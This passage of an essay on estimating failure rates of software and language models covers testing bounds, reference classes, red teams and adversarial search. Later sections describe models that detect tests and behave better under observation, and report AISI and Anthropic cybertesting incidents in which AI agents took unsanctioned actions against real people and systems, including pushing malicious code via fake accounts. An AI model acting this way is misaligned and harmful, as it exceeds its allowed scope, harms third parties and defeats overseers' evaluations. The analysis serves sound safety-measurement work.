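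Littlewood joined the thread with a passage he had first used thirty years earlier, in which he argued that the execution of software is a random process because the uncertainty lies mainly in the inputs. Tudor disagreed. He wrote that a program either works in its context of use or doesn't, and that the messiness of the world doesn't make its execution random. He also thought the idea did practical harm because officials who didn't understand the subject took the numbers in standards at face value, which cost industry and taxpayers money and held back the British nuclear sector. He wanted the material removed from the standard, or at least a clear warning that not everyone accepts it.

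Ladkin (2015) replied in the same thread with the construction that Wu and Hilton later used, in which the program is deterministic and only the input is random. He counted any output that differs from the one the specification requires as a failure. He imagined drawing a huge number of long input sequences and averaging the position of the first failure in each. That average is close to the mean number of demands before a failure, which is $1/p$ if the failure rate is $p$. For the model that fails on 50 of its million prompts, the mean is 20,000 prompts.

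Tudor accepted that the environment is random but still denied that software has a reliability. Littlewood (2015), in the same thread, offered to say "the reliability of a (software, environment) pair" instead. Another participant, Peter Bishop, wondered whether Tudor objected only to the term. Michael Holloway of NASA, writing in a personal capacity, said he would reserve "reliability" for things that degrade physically, to keep a clear distinction between bad behaviour that people designed into a system and bad behaviour that begins when a part stops working as designed. Tudor said he had come to the same conclusion. Littlewood thought a driver stuck in the rain would take little comfort from hearing that the car was not unreliable but merely had design faults. Holloway (2015) replied that the driver would understand the difference and be angrier about the design faults.

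By this point the two sides agreed on the facts. Tudor's 100% and 0% are the failure-free rates of one program under two operational profiles, and Littlewood's definition implies that they should differ. But the example shows why Tudor worried about standards, since a reader who sees a reliability figure without its profile can easily apply it to the wrong use. Neither side needed to settle whether the probabilities are chances. Papadopoulos (2015), also in the thread, defended probabilities as often the best and sometimes the only way to reason about complicated deterministic processes.

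Daniels and Tudor later objected to the usual calculations rather than the terminology. The calculations assume that every run of a program has the same probability of success, but many programs store information between runs, which can make this assumption false. In one of their examples, a program has a counter that can't go above 65,535, so it works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it completes 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and fails the next day.

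Treating everything from start-up to shutdown as a single run partly solves the counter problem. Ladkin and Littlewood require this for operating systems. Under that rule, 65,535 uses of the counter program without a restart count as one successful test, not 65,535, so the tester has no reason to be confident. The leap-day program's test did not represent real use, because the test period contained no 29 February.

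Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple safety interlock that stores nothing. A language model with fixed weights that answers each question in a new conversation is similar in this respect, apart from the effects of the shared server. An agent that keeps notes or works on the same files for days is more like the program with the counter.

Annex D is under revision. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the next edition, lists new wording, explanations and examples for the annex. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

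### The bound from failure-free tests

When failures are rare, naive sampling usually gives an estimate of zero, but a series of tests without a failure still rules out high failure rates. A program with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ tests drawn independently from the operational profile with probability $(1-p)^n$, and a program with a higher failure rate is less likely to pass them all. If a program passes every test, the tester can therefore claim with confidence $1-(1-p)^n$ that its failure rate is below $p$.

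To find the number of tests needed for a confidence level $c$, set $1-(1-p)^n = c$ and solve for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-c)}{p}.$$

For 95% confidence, $-\ln(0.05)$ is about 3, so a tester needs about $3/p$ tests without a failure. That is about 3,000 tests to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to support a rate below 1 in a million. For 99% confidence, the tester needs about $4.6/p$ tests.

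A confidence of 95% that the failure rate is below $p$ means that a program with a rate of $p$ or worse would have had at most a 5% probability of passing all the tests. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below $p$. Someone who had good reason to distrust the program beforehand could reasonably still think that its rate is $p$ or worse and that it passed by chance.

The tests also have to be independent draws. Sending a deterministic model the same prompt 3,000 times gives no more information than sending it once. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the test, and that the tester must detect every failure. A language model used as a judge may miss some. If it misses half of all failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2 in 1,000.

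Littlewood argues that correcting a fault in a program can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much harm the new fault might do. The cautious approach is to treat the corrected program as new and count only the tests run since the last change. By the same reasoning, a developer who retrains a model to remove a failure should start the count again.

### Sizewell B and one in a billion

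The original requirement for the software of the primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was that it fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the experts who assessed it agreed that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that this was enough. The evidence included intensive testing, but the tests weren't statistically representative of real demands, so the experts couldn't apply the bound directly and had to use judgement to combine several kinds of evidence.

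Civil aircraft have a far stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that the rule formally excludes software faults, but they argue that if the figure comes from an analysis of the risk to passengers, it has to cover every cause. They also defend the figure as reasonable, because it implies about a 10% probability of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

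| Claimed failure rate | Where the figure comes from | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | Sizewell B, as accepted | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | Sizewell B, as first required | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 1 in a million demands | Illustration | 3 million demands | 4.6 million demands |
| 1 in a billion hours | Civil aircraft | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

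The tests for Sizewell B are feasible, and Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of about 46,000 demands on its software. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so a thousand computers running in parallel would still need about 340 years. Daniels and Tudor also object to parallel testing because a million one-hour runs don't show how a program behaves in its second hour.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a person's prior beliefs and updates them on the evidence. Suppose that a program fails at an unknown constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, and that an observer initially gives every value of $\lambda$ equal weight. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, each value has a weight proportional to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, the probability of surviving that long. Averaging the probability of surviving another $t$ hours over these weights gives

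$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is 1/2, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To be 50% confident of a billion hours without failure, this observer would first have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failing. A stronger prior belief would shorten the observation needed, but that belief would need its own evidence. In one of their examples, a person who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe in that median before the test begins.

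Littlewood and Strigini conclude that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate that low for complex software before it goes into service. Even if engineers achieved it, they wouldn't know until the program had been in use for a very long time. Better statistics wouldn't help much, because the problem is a shortage of evidence. Some programs may still be that reliable. In his 2015 post, Littlewood inferred from hundreds of millions of flight hours that the critical computers of aircraft like the Airbus A320 fail about once in 100 million hours.

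Daniels and Tudor are more optimistic because of the safety record of airliners. As of their 2022 paper, software developed to DO-178C or its predecessor had been flying for nearly 30 years, and no one had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to such software failing to meet its requirements. But they acknowledge that some requirements were themselves dangerous. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight software met its requirements, so neither crash counts as a software failure if failure means departing from the specification.

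### Adams's data on rare faults

A very low failure rate is hard to reach by debugging as well as hard to prove. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. After 6,380 seconds of running, the system had failed 40 times, and the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as long, it had failed 130 times, and the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds, less than four times the earlier figure.

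In 1984, E. N. Adams published a study of problem reports for large IBM systems that sorted faults into eight classes by how often each would appear. A fault in the most frequent class would appear about once every 19 months. About a third of the faults in each of nine products belonged to the rarest class, and each such fault would appear about once in 5,000 years of operation.

The rare faults made up much of the total but caused few of the failures. For the first product in Adams's table, multiplying each class's share of the faults by its frequency shows that the rarest third of the faults would cause less than 1% of failures, while the most frequent 2% would cause about two thirds. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and correcting it improves the program less. Some corrections introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini cite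 evidence that in some large systems a correction eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine will appear about once a year across 5,000 machines. Whether a developer can ignore it depends on how many copies of the software are running and how bad the failure is.

### The probability of perfection

In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, many engineers who build critical software see an additional check as making it more likely that the program has no dangerous faults at all, and don't think in terms of failure rates. The probability of perfection is a person's credence that the program has no such faults, since the program itself either has them or doesn't. The model that fails on 50 of a million prompts is imperfect, but a tester who has run 1,000 of the million without a failure might still think that it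 could be perfect.

Suppose one program is 99% likely to be perfect but will fail on every run if it isn't. A second program is known to fail on 1% of inputs. Each has a 1% probability of failing on its next run. Over 1,000 runs, the first program still has a 1% probability of ever failing, while the second is almost certain to fail at least once. A single successful run would show that the first program is perfect but almost nothing about the second.

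Bertolino and Strigini combine the two kinds of probability in one formula. If $P_{\text{perf}}$ is the probability of perfection and $p$ is the failure rate the program has if it is faulty, the probability that it gets through $T$ demands without a failure is

$$P_{\text{surv}}(T) = P_{\text{perf}} + (1-P_{\text{perf}})(1-p)^T.$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, but the first doesn't change. A reactor protection system that faces 60 demands in its lifetime has a 94% probability of never failing if its failure rate is 1 in 1,000, even if it is certainly faulty. A critical system in a million cars might face three billion trips. If it is certainly faulty and its failure rate is 1 in a billion, the probability that it never fails is 5%. If there were a 90% probability that the system was perfect, the probability of no failures would be at least 90% for any number of trips.

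A number like 90% is hard to justify. One approach is to look at a company's record with similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all $n$ of its previous projects, and there is no other information, the probability that it succeeds on the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. This assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones and that the old programs are known to have been free of faults.

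A high probability of perfection is also no guide to how badly the program will behave if it has a fault. Bertolino and Strigini mention the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. They recommend realistic testing even for software its developers believe is perfect, because one test is enough to expose a fault like that.

Bertolino and Strigini think claims of perfection are plausible for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, and for specific kinds of failure that a formal proof excludes. They say most practitioners would give a popular word processor a negligible chance of being free of faults. A higher figure would be hard to defend for a large language model, which accepts far more varied requests and usually has no complete specification.

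But a simple program can back up a complicated one. At Sizewell B, the primary protection system had 100,000 lines of code, and its backup was a much simpler hard-wired system. Littlewood's calculation makes the worst-case assumption that an imperfect backup fails whenever the primary system does. If the backup is perfect, the whole system never fails. The probability of failure on demand is therefore at most the primary system's probability of failure multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect. If these are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the result is 1 in a million, which would take about 3 million failure-free tests to support directly.

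This multiplication requires the backup's perfection to be independent of the primary system's failures. Littlewood considers this assumption more plausible than the assumption that two imperfect programs fail independently. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because the teams made similar mistakes and partly because some inputs were harder. Whether the backup contains a fault doesn't depend on which input arrives, so difficult inputs can't make its perfection depend on the primary system's failures. The two could still be related if a careless company built both parts badly.

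## Choosing which alternatives count

For a reactor's protection system, the set of alternatives is fairly obvious, because the system has one job and engineers can study the emergencies that call for it. The developer of a language model has more choice. The alternatives could be the inputs that real users send, different wordings of one request, or inputs that people write to try to make the model fail. They could also be different random draws by the sampler or different training runs. The same model can have a different failure rate for each set.

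### One model with several failure rates

The model that fails on 50 of its million possible prompts had a failure rate of 5 in 100,000 because every prompt had the same weight. Suppose instead that each of the 50 failing prompts accounts for only 1 in 500 million user queries. The failure rate is then 1 in 10 million. A red team, a group that looks for failures on the developer's behalf, might generate each of the 50 with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Under the red team's weights, the failure rate is 1 in 200.

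| Source of prompts | Probability of each failing prompt | Failure rate | Expected failures in ten million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | 1 in a million | 5 in 100,000 | 500 |
| Users who rarely send the failing prompts | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| Red team's generator | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 50,000 |
| One fixed prompt | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or ten million |

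The red team's failure rate is 50,000 times the users' rate, although the model and the list of failing prompts are the same. A developer who quotes 1 in 10 million and a critic who quotes 1 in 200 can both be right, and they seem to disagree only because neither has said which input distribution they are using.

### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn illustrated this difficulty in 1876 with the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. The share of fifty-year-old Englishmen who reach that age differs from the share of people with consumption who do, and Smith belongs to both groups and to countless others. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class. A reference class is the group in which one counts the frequency, and a set of alternatives is a reference class with a weight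 for each member.

Prompts have the same problem. A parent's question about how much ibuprofen to give a six-year-old is a query, a medical query and a query about children's doses, so the failure rates for all three groups apply to it. A model might fail on 1 in a million queries overall, 1 in 10,000 medical queries and 1 in 500 queries about children's doses.

Using the narrowest class available has practical limits. For John Smith, the data soon run out, because few people share all his characteristics. For a deterministic model, the narrowest class is the complete input, where the failure rate is 0 or 1. That rate correctly answers the parent's exact question, but a tester can generally find it only by running the prompt, and by then the tester no longer needs a probability.

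The philosopher James Franklin has argued for choosing the class by its relevant features, meaning those that vary with the outcome. The number of bathrooms is relevant to the price of a house, but the owner's eye colour isn't. This rule excludes classes such as queries sent on a Tuesday, but it doesn't limit how many relevant features to include. In a deterministic model, all the relevant features together fix the output, so applying the rule fully gives a failure probability of 0 or 1 again.

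Where to stop depends on the decision and on what the person knows before the run. The parent knows the question is about a child's dose, so they should use the rate for such questions. A company deciding whether to release the model needs the rate over all the queries it expects. The choice of class still isn't arbitrary, because a class that suits one purpose can be badly wrong for another. If the parent relied on the rate for all queries, they would underestimate the risk by a factor of 2,000.

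### Users and red teams

Real user inputs, which software engineers call the operational profile, are the right set for predicting how often a model will fail in service. For a chatbot, they are hard to sample in advance because logs record what people asked an older model, and people ask for different things once a model improves. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used small ready-made sets of requests, partly because an ordinary prompt has a negligible probability of producing the failures they studied. They left estimates over an "in-the-wild" distribution of prompts to future work.

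Even with good logs, evaluators would have to choose between counting queries and counting users. If one company's software sends half of all queries, a fault limited to that software can cause a high failure rate per query but affect only one customer.

A red team's way of working also defines an input distribution, even though the team is trying to find particular bad inputs. This idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which describes joint research with Hilton and Wu. A red team that usually finds nothing may still have a small probability of success, which is the failure rate over the inputs its process can produce. With the generator in the table, a team that tries 600 independent prompts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

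Red teamers often read one answer before writing the next prompt, so their prompts aren't independent draws. The natural unit is then a whole session of attempts, and the failure rate is the proportion of sessions that produce a failure.

The failure rate under a red team measures how easily people with the team's skills and budget can make the model fail, which is what a company needs to know if it expects similar attackers. A high rate under a red team doesn't predict a high rate among users. Users may also cause failures more often than the team did, even if the team's rate was low. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may try inputs the team never considered, and that attackers may search with more resources than the team had.

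### Rewordings and random draws

Rewording a single request shows how much the result depends on the exact words. Lyon's counterfactual probability describes this fragility, which is unusually easy to check in a deterministic model. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, observes that such a model is a function from prompts to outputs. A tester can therefore find out what the model would have answered to a different question by running it on that question, whereas nobody can go back and toss the same coin slightly harder.

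The tester still has to specify where the paraphrases come from. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 rewordings of each request, and found that innocent changes of wording could shift the query risk by orders of magnitude. How much each wording counts in the average depends on how likely that model is to produce it. Real users might favour other wordings, which could give a different average risk.

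The query risk holds the prompt fixed and counts the sampler's random draws as the alternatives. These draws matter to someone who will send the same prompt many times, or who will press "try again" until the model complies. Greedy decoding removes them, which can hide harmful answers that the model would give when sampled. Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests to five models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Counting the random draws therefore makes Llama look less safe than Qwen, although the two look equally safe under greedy decoding. A single harmful answer in 10,000 is enough for a request to count toward the larger percentages, so they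 don't measure how often the models fail.

A tester can vary the wording and the random draws together in two ways. A sampled model uses a pseudorandom generator, so the tester could ask what a reworded prompt would have produced with the same seed, or run the reworded prompt with a fresh seed. Beckers argues for using a fresh seed as the general method, because the designers intend each token to be a random draw and the generator is only an implementation detail.

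Both methods give the same failure rate for each wording, but they can differ on how often two wordings fail together. Suppose each of two wordings fails for 2% of seeds. With fresh seeds, both fail in 0.04% of pairs of runs. With a shared seed, both fail in 0 to 2% of pairs, depending on how many seeds cause both to fail.

Changing the temperature changes more than changing the seed does. Beckers notes that different settings give different output distributions and are therefore different models. By that standard, Larsen's study tested 20 versions of each model, one for each sampling setting, and an average over them doesn't describe any system that someone would run.

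### Retrained versions

Training a neural network also involves random choices, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the training examples. A developer who repeated the training would get a slightly different model, with its own list of failing prompts. These retrained models are the right alternatives for judging a training method. If 3 of 100 training runs produced a dangerous model, a developer should hesitate to use the method again, even if the current model turned out safe.

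But the users of a released model all get the same version, so they can use the 3% only to judge how confident to be that they have a good one. If the three bad versions fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs and the rest never fail, the failure rate averaged over versions and inputs is 3 in 100,000, but no single version has that rate. As with the probability of perfection, a small chance of many failures and a near certainty of a few can have the same average.

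### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

A failure rate doesn't determine how failures cluster. Suppose that a deterministic model has a failure rate of $p$ equal to 1 in a million and receives $n$ equal to one million queries, each drawn independently from the input distribution. The expected number of failures is

$$np = 1,$$

and the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 63\%.$$

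The two numbers differ because some series of queries contain several failures. About 37% of series contain no failures, 37% contain exactly one and 26% contain two or more, for an average of one failure per series.

In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one failure as equal. They correctly state that a model receiving a million queries a day, with a risk of 1 in a million per query, would produce at least one harmful output a day on average. But their formula sets the chance of at least one failure approximately equal to $np$, which is 1 in this case. The approximation is good when $np$ is small. At 1,000 queries, both quantities are about 0.001. At a million, $np$ is 1, but the chance of at least one failure is about 0.63.

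Now suppose the million queries come in 1,000 blocks, each consisting of 1,000 copies of one prompt. This could happen if a company's software sends the same text every time someone presses a button. Only 1,000 prompts are drawn independently, so the chance of any failure is about 0.1%. But the expected number of failures is still one, because the model fails 1,000 times when a bad prompt comes up.

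Over 1,000 days of such traffic, the service with independent queries would have failures on about 632 days, usually one or two at a time. The service with blocks would have one bad day on average, with 1,000 failures, and a 37% chance of having no bad days. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the chance of at least one matters, and the service with blocks is much safer. If the harm adds up, as with small overcharges on customers' bills, the expected number of failures matters, and the two services are equally bad. A regulator might still fear the service with blocks more, because 1,000 simultaneous failures can overwhelm the people who have to deal with them.

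Random sampling changes how much the blocks matter. A model with a query risk of 1 in a million on every prompt has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the million queries, whether or not they come in blocks, since each run has its own random draws. An intermediate model might have a query risk of 1% on 1 prompt in 10,000 and none on the others, which again gives a failure rate of 1 in a million. The chance of at least one failure in the blocks is then about 9.5%, and a bad block would contain about ten failures. The three models have the same failure rate and differ only in how the query risk is spread over the prompts.

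The chance of at least one failure is never greater than the expected number of failures, $np$, even if the queries depend on each other. A developer who doesn't know how the queries cluster can therefore use $np$ as an upper limit on that chance.

### Distribution shift

Even a perfectly measured failure rate can become wrong without any change to the model. Suppose that the 50 failing prompts all concern an obscure tax deduction, which is why users rarely send them. If a newspaper then publishes an article about the deduction, the 50 prompts might rise to 1% of all queries. The failure rate goes from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, and a service with ten million queries a day goes from one failure a day to 100,000. This is distribution shift, and the size of the shift puts a limit on the damage. Let $D$ be the old input distribution and $D'$ the new one. If no input has become more than $k$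 times as probable as before, so that $D'(x) \le k\,D(x)$ for every $x$, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim D'}[C(M(x)) = 1] \;\le\; k \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

The new failure rate is at most $k$ times the old one, because the total probability of the failing inputs can't have grown by more than that factor. In the tax example, $k$ is 100,000 and the rate rises by the full factor. A model that fails on 1 in a billion inputs would fail on at most 1 in a million after a shift with $k = 1{,}000$.

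The limit is useful only if the test could have drawn every input that arises in use. If the test distribution gives an input a probability of zero, no value of $k$ satisfies the condition, and the measured rate provides no guarantee about that input. A tester who knows the new distribution can reweight the results only for prompts that were in the test.

### Models that detect tests

A harder case is a model that behaves differently because it has detected a test. This is still a kind of distribution shift, since something in the input must reveal the test, such as an invented company name or an implausibly convenient file. But here the features that distinguish tests from real use also affect whether the model fails, whereas in an ordinary shift any such connection is accidental. The test inputs therefore aren't a sample of the inputs that matter.

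Suppose that a model never fails on inputs it classifies as tests, and fails on 1 in 1,000 of the rest. It classifies 99% of test inputs and 5% of real inputs as tests. Its failure rate is then 1 in 100,000 in testing and about 1 in 1,050 in use, which is 95 times as high. The model has a 97% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, after which the usual calculation would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The rate in use is only just below that. After 100,000 tests, the tester might well see one failure and estimate the rate at 1 in 100,000, which is correct for testing but far too low for use.

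The Alignment Research Center sees one way testing could still expose a model that hides harmful aims during tests. Such a model will probably fail to recognise a few tests, so its rate of catastrophic behaviour over the test inputs should be higher than that of a harmless model, which would hardly ever take a catastrophic action by accident because such actions are complicated. A rough estimate would be enough if it showed that the rate isn't practically zero. Naive sampling can't show this when the mistakes are very rare, so the group wants methods that don't depend on finding a failing input. Such an estimate would show that something was wrong with the model, but it wouldn't measure how often the model would fail in use, and it wouldn't detect a model that recognised every test.

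How often current models detect tests is uncertain. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. A model can consider this without acting on it, so the 29% doesn't show how much failure rates measured in tests differ from those in use.

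An openly artificial test could also overstate a model's failure rate in ordinary use, if the model is more willing to do harm when it classifies its surroundings as simulated. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not.

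### Ten runs in 122

A case from August 2026 shows how many of these choices can go unstated when a result is given as one percentage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the runs, or 8.2%, an AI agent took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

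In every run, the agent had to solve a challenge on one of two simulated networks. For all runs, AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and had turned off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. It had not told the agents to avoid the kind of action that followed. The 8.2% is a failure rate under those conditions, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The public can't buy the models in that configuration.

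The model, the network, the random draws and the quality of the instructions all varied between runs. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. The error doesn't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in some runs where they had the information they needed.

The differences between models were large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, and the tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

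| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The overall figure depends on how often AISI happened to run each model. Weighting the seven models equally would have given 3.4%. The zero for the other five is also weak evidence. Even if they were a single model, 44 independent runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 6.6%.

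The runs weren't independent either. AISI found that later agents had discovered and used things an earlier agent had left behind, and that most of the 19 separate actions it counted came from one sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs had been independent, 10 failures would give a standard 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% for the failure rate. Because the runs influenced one another, the true uncertainty is larger.

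Anthropic later replayed the most serious run by restarting Mythos 5 many times from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models under similar conditions. The 83% is compatible with the 20.9% in the table because restarting from a fixed point makes every earlier step part of the input, so only the random draws after that point vary. The replays also don't measure how often the other models would have reached such a point on their own.

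A small change to the fixed part had a large effect. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when the researchers edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people, the share of replays in which it began the attack fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, evidence that the people were real made little difference. The model stopped in 5% of replays with such evidence and 2% without it.

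Replays can also show that an observed outcome was unusual. In one of the four earlier incidents, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack after it identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases. A tester who saw only the original run might have concluded that the model would reliably stop.

The rates for the earlier incidents vary even more widely. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs with behaviour of that severity, or about 1 in 69 million. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the same model was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such an attack, while the researchers built the simulation to provide one. Neither number predicts how often the model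 would do this for a customer. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, so that situation had a probability of zero in its tests.

In the simulation, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better in such tests because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. An improvement due to training has a good chance of carrying over to real use. But if the models have only become better at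 recognising tests, their failure rate in real use may not have fallen at all.

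## Searching for inputs that cause failure

Random testing finds rare failures slowly because it doesn't use earlier results to choose the next input. For the model that fails on 50 of its million prompts, it takes 20,000 runs on average to find a failing prompt. An adversarial search uses earlier results to choose each input, and can be much faster. But, as with a red team, the share of its inputs that cause failures isn't the failure rate over users' queries.

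### Search as an optimisation problem

An adversarial search needs a space of inputs $X$, a score $s(x)$ for how close an input comes to causing a failure, and a rule for choosing the next attempt. The aim is to find the input with the highest score:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} s(x).$$

The failure criterion is a poor score because it is 0 for nearly every input, so a tester who changes a few words can't tell whether the change helped. The model's token probabilities are more informative. If the failure is a particular harmful sentence $y$, the score can be $\log p_M(y \mid x)$, the logarithm of the probability that the model $M$ produces $y$ in response to $x$. A rewording that raises this probability from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million improves the score, even though the tester could never draw enough samples to see the sentence under either wording.

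Many kinds of failure can be worded in many ways, so a classifier or judge model usually scores the responses. The search will exploit the scorer's mistakes too. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, a toxicity classifier gave a score of 0.99 out of 1 to a chatbot's odd but fairly harmless reply that cats can't be friends with people because they aren't sentient. None of the human participants in the study got a response that scored above 0.5, which the researchers took as evidence of the strength of automated search. Part of the difference between the human and automated results may come from replies that merely fool the classifier.

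### Three kinds of search

Gradient-guided token substitution uses the model's weights. The gradient measures how much the score would change if the numbers that represent each token moved slightly. A program uses it to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on the candidates, keeps the best one and repeats. The trial runs are necessary because tokens are discrete, so the gradient for a tiny change is only a rough guide to the effect of swapping one word for another. Nothing in the score rewards ordinary language, and the result is often gibberish. As Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, such strings are easy to detect and block. (Some methods for estimating failure rates use a gradient search as one of their steps.)

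A language model can also write the test inputs. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model wrote questions, the target model answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. The researchers found tens of thousands of failures this way, and used similar methods to find replies that leaked private training data or directed users to real people's phone numbers. The tester can prompt the writing model, or train it with the classifier's score as the reward. The questions are fluent, and the tester doesn't need the target's weights.

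The third kind of search looks for descriptions of situations, such as "the query asks for travel advice and wants a numbered list". A language model turns each description into many concrete queries, and the description's score is an average over the target's responses to them.

### Redwood's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is a study from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It examined a system that had to continue short stories without injuring any character. A language model wrote the next sentence, and a classifier was meant to reject sentences in which someone got hurt. A failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

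The researchers used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong, training the model on them, and searching again. Contractors first wrote such inputs by hand. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased them. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier and suggested replacements.

The team then tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets that nobody had written to cause failures. Of these, 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier and the fully trained one each missed two of those, or about 1 failure in 50,000 snippets. Yet contractors needed an average of only 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier by hand, or 13 minutes with the tool. After the training, they needed 44 minutes by hand and 26 minutes with the tool.

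The training therefore roughly doubled the effort needed to find a failure but had no visible effect on the failure rate over ordinary snippets. A real effect could easily have gone undetected, since the best and worst of the four classifiers differed by a single miss. The search times also depend on who was searching. Members of the research team used the same tool to construct more blatant failures than the contractors had found. The low failure rate also had a drawback, because the classifiers rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets.

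Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to do the contractors' job and didn't succeed, but later groups did. Other researchers changed the goal. Wu and Hilton present their work as an alternative to adversarial training, in which the tester estimates the total probability of the bad inputs instead of finding some and training on them. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a search for bad outputs rather than bad inputs. A second model learns to sample outputs that the main model ought to avoid, so that further training can make them less likely.

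### What one failing input proves

One failing input proves that a failure exists. It gives some information about frequency only if the tester also knows how probable that input is. The failure rate is the sum of $D(x)$ over every failing input, so the failing inputs that a search has found give a lower limit:

$$\sum_{x \in F} D(x) \;\le\; \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1],$$

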